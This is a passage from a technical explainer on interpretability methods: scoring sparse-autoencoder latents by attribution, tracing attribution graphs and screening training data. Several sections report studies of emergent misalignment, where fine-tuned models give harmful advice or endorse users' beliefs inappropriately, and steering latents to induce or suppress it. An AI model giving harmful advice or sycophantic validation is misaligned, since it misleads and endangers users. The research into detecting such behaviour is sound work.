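Change in activation was also a poor guide to which latents mattered most. The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase, and the other nine selected latents ranked between 31st and 573rd. This method could not have found any effective latents outside the first 1,000.

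The first stage also depended on prompts that revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three leading sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. They describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

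### Replication in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two Gemma models, a Llama model and a Qwen model, using public SAEs. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice from the same domain, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. The models fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

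They took the 200 latents with the largest activation increases for each domain and chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About a fifth of these induced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Randomly chosen latents from the same top 200 had almost no effect, so selecting by description helped. But among the latents they tested, the size of the activation change did not correlate with the steering effect.

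A latent that can cause a behaviour did not necessarily cause it in a given case. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents best at inducing misalignment failed to suppress it across all domains in models misaligned by fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the latent matches the mechanism at work in the model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested the role of such latents during training. They selected latents in Llama 3.1 8B by how much their activation changed, then by the effect of steering them in both directions. They then fine-tuned the model again with a penalty for moving those latents in the direction associated with misalignment. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six domains. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Misalignment returned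 with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other latents or layers.

### Deriving a one-pass score

Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate each latent's effect on a particular response. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over a large set of prompts, and $d_i$ the latent's decoder direction, with length 1. Mean ablation replaces the part of $a_t$ along $d_i$ with its average value:

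$$a_t' = a_t - \bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)\, d_i$$

Let $L$ be the model's loss on the response, which is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, so it rises if ablation makes the response less likely. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids a separate run for each latent by assuming that the loss changes in proportion to the activation. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, then

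$$L(a_t') - L(a_t) \;\approx\; g_t\cdot(a_t' - a_t) \;=\; -(g_t\cdot d_i)\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution score. Its first factor, $-(g_t\cdot d_i)$, estimates how much a small push along the direction $d_i$ would help the response. The second factor measures how far the activation extends along that direction compared with the average.

A latent usually scores high because it is unusually active and supports the response. But it can also score high when it opposes the response and is less active than usual, because the two negative factors multiply to a positive score. A latent for refusing harmful requests could score high in this way, and the remedy would then be to strengthen it, not remove it. In one Llama model, fine-tuning had suppressed a latent for the assistant describing its role, and Vetter and colleagues found that adding it back cut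 misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

### The procedure

Many latents support any fluent response, harmful or not, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare two responses to the same prompt.

1. **Collect pairs.** Find prompts that sometimes lead to the unwanted behaviour. Sample responses until each prompt has one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.
2. **Compute gradients.** For each response, run a backward pass from its loss to the middle-layer activations on the prompt's tokens.
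3. **Score the latents.** Apply the formula to every latent at every token of the prompt, then average over the tokens.
4. **Subtract.** Take each latent's score for the bad response and subtract its score for the good one.
5. **Select.** Average these differences over all pairs and keep the 100 latents with the largest values.
6. **Steer.** Add or subtract each of the 100 directions while the model generates new responses, and have another model grade the results.

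The responses should come from the model under study. If another model wrote them, the scores would show only what could have made this model produce the text.

Because both responses follow the same prompt, the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical, and only the gradients differ. If $g_t$ belongs to the bad response and $g_t'$ to the good one, the difference in scores at one token simplifies to

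$$-\bigl((g_t - g_t')\cdot d_i\bigr)\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Each score estimates how much ablating a latent's direction at a given prompt token would lower the log-odds of the bad response relative to the good one. The scores cover only the prompt, so a latent that becomes active only after the model starts writing receives no attribution.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and the prompt has a single token. The activation is $a = (2, 1)$ and the average is $\bar a = (0.5, 1)$, so they differ by $(1.5, 0)$. Two latents have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient is $(-0.4, 0.1)$ for the bad response and $(0.1, 0.2)$ for the good one.

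| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation above average, $(a-\bar a)\cdot d$ | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient along the direction, bad response | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| Score, bad response | 0.60 | 0.144 |
| Gradient along the direction, good response | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Score, good response | −0.15 | −0.198 |
| Difference | 0.75 | 0.342 |

Latent 1 makes the bad response more likely and the good one less likely, so subtracting the good response's score from the bad one's increases its lead over the other latents. A difference of 0.75 means ablating the latent's direction should multiply the odds of the bad response over the good one by about $e^{-0.75}$, or 0.47.

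Latent 2's score is misleading because it comes only from the overlap between its direction and latent 1's. The activation differs from the average by exactly 1.5 times latent 1's direction, so an SAE could represent this difference with latent 1 at 1.5 and latent 2 inactive.

This happens because the formula doesn't use the SAE's encoder. As a simplification, Dupre la Tour and Mossing project the activation onto each decoder direction without checking whether the latent is active. Ablating direction 2 would have an effect, but it would move the activation to $(1.46, 0.28)$, changing the second coordinate even though it was already at its average. With 2 million directions in a space of far fewer dimensions, some must overlap like this, so the top 100 may contain several latents that have high attribution scores because of the same cause.

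The overlap also means that these scores can't be added up. Returning the whole activation to its average would lower the log-odds by an estimated 0.75, but the two scores sum to 1.09. The previous section recommended adding up scores across a group of split latents, which requires using the encoder's latent values $z_i$ instead. Multiplying $-(g\cdot d_i)$ by $z_i$ gives 0.75 for latent 1 and 0 for latent 2 in this example.

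However, the projection can help with absorption. If a "starts with S" latent does not activate on the word "short", its encoder-based score is zero, but the projection can still show that its direction is present in the activation. Computing both scores adds little work. A large difference between them may be due to overlap or absorption, and checking which other latents are active can help identify the cause.

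### When the approximation fails

The score is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. Suppose a response's loss is $1 - \sigma(p)$, where $p$ is the activation along some direction and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. If $p$ is 6 and its average is 0, ablation raises the loss by 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the one-pass score is only 0.015. A cause can score near zero because it is so strong that small changes to it barely affect the loss.

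Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points, reduces this error. With ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 6, the estimate in this example rises to 0.42.

Relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP, needs one backward pass and holds nonlinear steps fixed. Layer normalisation, for example, divides an activation by a measure of its overall size. Relevance propagation treats that divisor as a constant, while an ordinary gradient includes the effect of changing it. The result depends more on what each input contributed to the actual output than on how a tiny change in that input would affect it.

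*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of one-pass estimate with the true effects of swapping activations between two prompts. It used 100 pairs of prompts like the earlier sentence in which John gives Mary a book. The table shows how well each kind of estimate correlated with the true effects in the residual stream.

| Model | Ordinary gradient | Relevance propagation |
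|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 |

These correlations are for whole activation vectors, not single latents. For SAE latents in Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that relevance propagation produced circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B.

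Arora and colleagues saw no improvement from relevance propagation over integrated gradients for latents in the residual stream, so the results for neurons don't carry over directly. Relevance propagation is still attractive there because it needs only a tenth of the backward passes. A sensible approach is to compute the ordinary score first, then recompute the scores of the top latents with integrated gradients and check whether their order changes.

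### Predicted and actual effects

Even the ordinary gradient is often a good predictor of the effect of changing a single latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this with public SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks had short, known answers, such as a country's capital or the result of an addition.

The gradient correctly predicted whether setting one latent to zero would make the answer more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where it had any effect. A linear probe, which predicts the answer's probability from how active the latent is, was right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than guessing, partly because many of the probe's predictions were exactly zero, which counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token, where many of the latents were never active.

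The gradient predicted the effect of small amounts of steering almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues steered by about the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half, so an attribution score doesn't reliably predict the effect of strong steering.

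These results support the basic approximation more than OpenAI's exact formula. Guo and colleagues used the encoder's activation instead of the projection that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use, and measured short answers rather than long, open-ended responses.

### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied their procedure to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable responses. Many of the top 100 latents had decoder directions that promoted words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Subtracting many of these directions made the model less misaligned, and adding them to a separate, well-behaved model made it more misaligned.

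The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This case used 148 pairs. Again, many of the top latents could reduce the behaviour in the original model or induce it in another.

In both cases, they also selected 100 latents by the older method, using the difference in activation between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. The attribution list contained more latents that could change the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

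This is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist, but the formula may not account for all of the improvement. The attribution method used pairs of responses labelled for the behaviour, while the older method compared two models that could differ in other ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the older method to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many activations unrelated to the problem.

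Steering also tests something slightly different from what the score estimates. If adding a direction makes a well-behaved model misaligned, the direction can cause the behaviour, but it may not have caused the 35 original responses. Subtracting it from the misaligned model comes closer to testing that. The most direct test would be to ablate each of the 100 directions on the original pairs, which would take about 7,000 forward passes for the first case study.

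The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It also steered most strongly towards each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its decoder direction promoted words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and it was most active on emotionally charged political writing. Steering with it made the model produce aggressive and inflammatory text, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" latent.

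They found the overlap surprising, since giving harmful advice and agreeing too readily with a user seem to have little in common. The two behaviours may share a mechanism. But a direction that makes text more extreme might encourage many kinds of bad response, in which case identifying this latent would do little to explain the specific cause of either behaviour. Scoring the latent on several unrelated behaviours would help distinguish these explanations.

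### Activation, gradient and attribution

Ranking latents by activation, by gradient or by attribution can give very different results. The values below are invented examples for a single response containing reckless advice.

| Latent | Activation above average | Gradient effect, $-(g\cdot d)$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Threats | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
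| Reckless advice | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Ranking by activation puts the latent for numbered lists first, although it has almost no effect on whether the model gives this response. Ranking by gradient puts the latent for threats first, because a small increase in its activation would make the response much more likely, but it is barely active on this prompt. Attribution multiplies activation by gradient, which puts the latent for reckless advice first.

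Guo and colleagues prove that activation data alone generally isn't enough to determine which latents affect a model's output. In one of their examples, two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet changing it has no effect on the output. Latents that tend to be active together can mislead a researcher in the same way.

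They also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, chosen afterwards as an illustration. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activation-based test ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. The gradient predicted both results closely.

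In every combination of model and task, sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. Their advantage over sets chosen by the more elaborate activation-based test was less consistent, appearing in three of the four models.

The gradient is more useful for choosing how to steer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend it for finding the directions that could best push a model towards a given response, and attribution for finding those that did cause the response. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use both in an image model. They choose latents by the size of activation times gradient, so that each one is both present in the image and influential, then weight the chosen directions by gradient alone to change the image. They take absolute values before adding up a latent's scores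 from different parts of the image, because opposite effects could otherwise cancel and make the latent appear irrelevant.

OpenAI's procedure can hide a latent in the same way when it averages over a prompt's tokens, so researchers should check the scores for individual tokens before dropping a latent from the list.

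## Following effects from one layer's latents to the next

The one-pass score ranks the latents of a single layer by their effect on a response, but it doesn't show what made those latents active. An attribution graph traces their activation back to latents in earlier layers. Its nodes are the latents active on one prompt, across several layers, and each edge estimates how strongly an earlier latent affects a later one.

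### What an edge measures

Take one SAE at some layer and a second SAE at the next layer. Between them, the model's attention and feed-forward computation (a block) turns the earlier activation into the later one. The edges from the first SAE's latents to the second's form the matrix

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

$D$ is the earlier SAE's decoder. Its column $d_i$ gives the direction in which the activation moves when latent $i$'s value rises. $J$ is the Jacobian of the block, a matrix of derivatives that converts a small movement of the earlier activation into the resulting movement of the later one. $E$ is the later SAE's encoder, whose row $e_j$ converts that movement into a change in latent $j$'s encoder score. This is the number that the SAE computes for each latent before it determines which ones are active. A single edge is

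$$W_{ji} = e_j \cdot J d_i$$

which is the derivative of the later latent's score with respect to the earlier latent's value. If $W_{ji}$ is 0.4 and latent $i$ has a value of 3, setting latent $i$ to zero should lower latent $j$'s score by about 1.2. This is only exact if the block behaves linearly over the whole change. $J$ also differs from one prompt to the next, so an edge describes one prompt, not a permanent connection in the model.

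### Anthropic's graphs

MLPs make these edges hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead use transcoders, which resemble SAEs except that the encoder reads an MLP's input and the decoder tries to reproduce the MLP's output. A transcoder's latents can therefore stand in for the MLP.

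Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built Anthropic's graphs from cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. Everything between one latent's decoder and another's encoder is then linear, and the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

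$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's value, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines a decoder, a Jacobian and an encoder as before, summed over the layers that the source writes to. The edge therefore measures the source's contribution to the target's score, whereas $W_{ji}$ measures sensitivity. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of edge with a separate transcoder for each layer.

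In one example, an 18-layer research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote their first letters, and from there to latents for saying "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for one of these words, the corresponding first-letter latents became less active, as expected from the graph.

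### What the error nodes hide

The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the modified model's top next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. They therefore added error nodes to each graph, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on that prompt, so the output matches exactly by construction. Error nodes are unlabeled and have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there.

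In a representative graph, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from latents or prompt tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 78% of the input still came from latents or prompt tokens, but only 37% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt, because the paths were longer and so more likely to include an error node.

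The gaps can occur where an explanation matters most. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Ablation shows that SAE errors matter too. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream damaged their circuits far more than removing those in attention and MLP outputs. A small follow-up project on Gemma-2-2B used phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Replacing most of the residual-stream errors on the last word with their averages reduced faithfulness from 1 to 0.13. Restoring the top 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

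Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through those latents. The errors may contain features that the SAEs missed, or partial results that the model combines over several layers. Removing the errors may also give later layers an unfamiliar input that they can't process properly. Unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation, because swapping in errors from a prompt with the other verb form made that form more likely.

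The exact figures should be read with caution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a single circuit's measured faithfulness changed with the type of ablation, the token positions included and the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

### How well the edges predict

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence on later latents, as computed from the graph, and the measured effect of ablating it. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for similar graphs of image-generation models. However, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed in these tests, which almost guarantees that direct edges will be confirmed, so the results are mainly a test of longer paths.

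The graphs do less well on those. One layer after a change, the direction of its effect in the graph's linearised model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the direction in the real model, and the agreement declined over later layers. With larger dictionaries, the error nodes accounted for less, so the graphs were more complete, but there were signs that this agreement was slightly worse.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also can't explain how the model chose where to attend. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option. The graphs leave out inactive latents by default as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when the question is about something familiar.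 To explain a made-up answer, a researcher may need to know why those latents were inactive.

### A tiny change can swap two latents

Inactive latents cause a further problem in TopK SAEs, because slightly different scores can change which latents are active. Suppose the later SAE has four latents and $k = 2$. Ablating an earlier latent changes the four scores slightly, and the block is linear enough for the graph to predict those changes exactly.

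| Latent | Score before | Change | Score after | True value after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −0.05 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 2.02 | −0.03 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2.00 | +0.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 were active before the ablation, and latents 1 and 3 were active after it. No score moved by more than 0.05, but latent 2's value fell from 2.02 to zero and latent 3's rose from zero to 2.02. A standard attribution graph misses both jumps because it updates only the latents that were already active.

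Karl Li proposed a correction in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. A latent's margin is how far its score would have to move, with the others fixed, to change whether it is active. In the example, latent 2 has a margin of 0.02 and latent 3 a margin of −0.02. Let $p$ hold the scores before the ablation and $\delta$ the predicted changes in them. The standard graph adds $\delta$ only to the values of latents that were already active. The corrected version, called the margin graph, adds it to every score and then selects the top $k$ again:

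$$\text{TopK}(p + \delta)$$

The margin graph gets all four values in the table right.

### How often the selection changes

Li tested both graphs on five public pairs of TopK SAEs and one pair of ReLU SAEs, setting one active latent at a time to zero at 512 positions in held-out text. Each error below is the size of the mistake in the predicted change divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1.

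| SAE pair | Ablations that changed the active set | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
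| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

In the TopK pairs, latents that entered or left the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values when the set changed. In the ReLU pair they accounted for 5%, because a ReLU latent's value rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. JumpReLU and BatchTopK latents also jump at a threshold, but Li didn't test either type.

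Reducing a latent's value by 10%, rather than removing the latent, changed the active set in only 19% to 25% of cases, and the errors of both graphs were small. An edge can therefore accurately predict the effect of a slight change to a latent but be badly wrong about the effect of removing it.

The margin graph became less accurate when Li removed several latents at once. On the pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, its error was 0.670 with all 16 active latents removed, higher than the standard graph's 0.631. Using integrated gradients with five points and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

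On an A100 graphics processor, the margin graph was also slower than rerunning the block, which gives the true answer. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and rerunning took 2.9. Rerunning was still faster at 768 interventions, the most that Li timed on the A100. On an Apple M4, the margin graph had become faster by 192 interventions.

### Better predictions of latents, worse predictions of behaviour

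Li then tested whether the more accurate latent values better predicted the model's output. The prompts were phrases like "The author near the cabinets", after which Pythia-70M should prefer "is" to "are". For each ablation or weaker intervention at layer 3, Li inserted the predicted latent values at layer 4, kept the old reconstruction error and ran the rest of the model. For the 4,893 interventions that had more than a minimal effect, the table compares the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the true change.

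| Latent values inserted at layer 4 | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random new latents | 0.185 |
| Values before the intervention | 0.237 |
| True values after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the true latent values did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The problem is therefore not just that the margin graph makes mistakes. With $r$ for the reconstruction error, a change in the activation has two parts:

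$$\Delta x = \Delta \hat{x} + \Delta r$$

In the four-latent example, suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Swapping latent 2 for latent 3 then moves the reconstruction by about 2.86. If the model's activation moved by only 0.1, the reconstruction error must have changed by at least 2.76, cancelling nearly all of the swap. Inserting the new latent values but keeping the old error would therefore move the activation by about 2.86 instead of 0.1.

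The same thing happened in the real SAEs. When the active set changed, the latents that entered or left typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the activation moved. The margin graph better predicts the SAE's selection rule, but the model doesn't use that rule. The standard graph misses these jumps, and on this task its smaller changes came closer to the model's behaviour. This was one task on one pair of SAEs, so the ranking of the two graphs may differ elsewhere.

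Leaving out the change in the reconstruction error also makes predictions inaccurate along paths that pass through more than one block. Li predicted latents at layer 5 from changes at layer 3. Passing only the change in layer 4's latents to the next block gave prediction errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.996 with layer 4's true latent values. Computing the derivative through both blocks without converting to latents in between gave an error of 0.053. Anthropic's graphs, which use transcoders, also hold their error nodes constant. This may contribute to their declining accuracy over several layers, although Li didn't study transcoders.

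### Using an SAE trained from another seed

SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their latents, so an attribution graph may change when the SAEs are retrained. Li trained six pairs of SAEs from different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents and 32 active per token. Matching latents one to one reproduced only 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edges.

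Combining latents worked better. Let $E$, $D$ and $W$ be SAE B's encoder, decoder and graph, and suppose that SAE A's decoder directions and encoder rows are weighted sums of B's. With the weights in two matrices, $R$ and $S$, A's decoder is $DR$ and its encoder is $SE$. A's graph is then

$$(SE)\,J\,(DR) = S\,(EJD)\,R = S\,W\,R$$

which follows exactly from B's. Real SAEs only satisfy these equations approximately. With up to 32 of B's latents in each combination, Li recovered 57% of the full graph and 85% of the part between A's active latents.

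The second figure fell to 47% when B's graph included only its own active latents, as a standard graph would. Most of the loss came from latents just below B's cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth is about 1,600 latents at each token, too many for anyone to read. Two graphs that show only a short list of active latents can therefore look different even when the underlying connections largely agree.

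### Before trusting an edge

An edge is best treated as a prediction to test, for example when a graph links a latent for medical advice to a later one for reckless recommendations.

1. Check how much of the later latent's input comes from error nodes. If it is most of the input, the graph has not identified the main cause.
2. Compare the predicted score change with the later latent's margin. If they are of similar size, or the cutoff could move, keep the scores of inactive latents and select again.
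3. Set the earlier latent to zero in the real model and recompute everything after it, including attention and the later SAE's reconstruction error. The *circuit-tracer* package lets researchers set transcoder latents to chosen values. Try a smaller reduction too, since the result may differ.
4. Measure the response as well as the later latent. A latent can switch off while the model's activation, and its answer, barely change.
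5. For a path across several layers, test the effect of the first latent on the last one directly. Confirming each step separately can miss effects that pass through the reconstruction errors.
6. If the conclusion depends on one particular latent, repeat the analysis with an SAE trained from another seed and look for a combination of latents with the same effect.

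## Screening training data by the latents it activates

The way to connect latents with training data that takes the least compute is to find the documents that activate them. A researcher runs the training set through a model and its SAE, records which latents each document activates, and compares the records of two datasets. This takes one forward pass per document and no gradients. A related shortcut, covered in the next section, ranks documents by their projection on one chosen direction.

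### The procedure

1. Choose a model to read the text. It doesn't have to be the model under study. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, read other models' data and outputs with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE of 65,536 latents.
2. Select the tokens that matter. In chat data, for example, keep prompts and responses apart.
3. Pool each latent's values over the document into one number. The resulting list of numbers, one per latent, is the document's SAE embedding.
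4. Count a latent as present in a document if its pooled value is above a threshold.
5. For each latent, subtract the share of documents containing it in one dataset from the share in the other.
6. Correct for the number of latents tested, then read examples for those that remain.

Jiang and colleagues kept up to 200 latents whose frequencies differed by more than 3 percentage points. They wrote new labels for these latents because published labels can be wrong. A language model then merged the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a second model checked every response for each proposed property.

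The SAE came with labels for only 61,521 of its latents, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful ones. An audit using these labels could therefore miss harmful content.

The choice of pooling can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in a document of 100 tokens, latent A has a value of 8 on one token and latent B has a value of 0.5 on every token.

| Pooling | Latent A | Latent B |
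|---|---|---|
| Active anywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 8 | 50 |

The maximum activation suits properties that may appear only once in a text, such as an insult, while the mean suits properties of the whole text, such as its language. Thresholds don't transfer between SAEs, because their activations differ in scale. Jiang and colleagues took the maximum and counted any activation above zero, while *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 10.

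Document length can also distort the comparison. In Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and the number of latents it activated. If one dataset has longer documents, many latents will look more common in it for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by comparing documents of similar length.

### Testing thousands of latents at once

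Suppose a researcher splits a single dataset at random into two halves and tests 16,384 latents for a difference in frequency, accepting any with a p-value below 0.05. There is nothing to find, but the expected number of accepted latents is

$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

The true number will be somewhat lower if many latents are rare, because with an exact test, a latent active in five documents can't reach the threshold even if all five fall in the same half.

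False positives can also obscure real differences. If 1,000 latents truly differ and the test detects 800 of them, it will also flag about 769 of the other 15,384, so nearly half of the latents it flags will be false positives. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), most uncorrected discoveries from an SAE with 32,000 latents may be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.000003 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted latents, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends for exploratory work. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

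$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{16{,}384} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts that latent and all those before it. If it accepts 700 latents, the threshold is about 0.002, or 700 times Bonferroni's.

Latents that tend to be active together complicate the screening because they produce false positives in clusters. A simple check is to shuffle the documents between the two datasets, repeat the comparison several times and count how many latents pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes a more elaborate method, knockoffs, which compares each latent with an artificial copy that keeps its correlations with other latents but has no link of its own to the outcome.

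A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. With 100,000 documents in each dataset, a latent present in 10% of one and 11% of the other easily passes the Bonferroni threshold. Requiring a minimum difference, such as the 3 percentage points Jiang and colleagues use, removes such cases, but it can also remove real differences that are split across several latents. If a 6-point difference is divided equally among six latents, each differs by only 1 point, so none meets the minimum unless the researcher groups them first.

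### Comparing datasets

Jiang and colleagues first tested their method on known differences, such as film genres and rewrites of a text in another tone. A language model scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the top five latents matched the true difference. The latents averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones, while asking GPT-5 to describe the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so an SAE is probably unnecessary when the difference is obvious.

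Latents worked better for comparing the responses of different models to the same prompts. They revealed larger differences, on average, than a language model found by reading the responses, at between an eighth and half of the cost. For example, they showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

The same records can show which latents tend to occur together, for example one in the prompt and another in the response. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents containing each latent and $p_{ij}$ is the share containing both, Jiang and colleagues compute

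$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\bigl(p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)\bigr)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. If one latent activates on 10% of prompts, another activates on 2% of responses, and 1.5% of examples have both, the score is 0.48. An SAE with 65,536 latents has over 2 billion pairs, so chance matches are a much bigger problem than with single latents. Jiang and colleagues looked for high-scoring pairs with dissimilar labels, then checked them against the text.

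In 10,000 fine-tuning examples for Tulu-3, an open chat model, this showed that latents for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompt often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. When Jiang and colleagues gave Tulu-3 new prompts, it used the phrase on maths problems that had several parts and featured a character, and on some coding problems of that kind. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tune of the same base model, never used it. This is good evidence that Tulu-3 learned the phrase from its fine-tuning data, although comparing it with the base model itself would have been more direct.

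*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to images. It compares the full distribution of a latent's values in the two datasets, not just how often the latent is active, so it also detects differences in how strongly the latent activates. In one type of test, both datasets contained pictures of dogs, but dogs with surfboards appeared only in one and dogs with motorcycles only in the other. These distinctive pictures could make up as little as 5% of a dataset.

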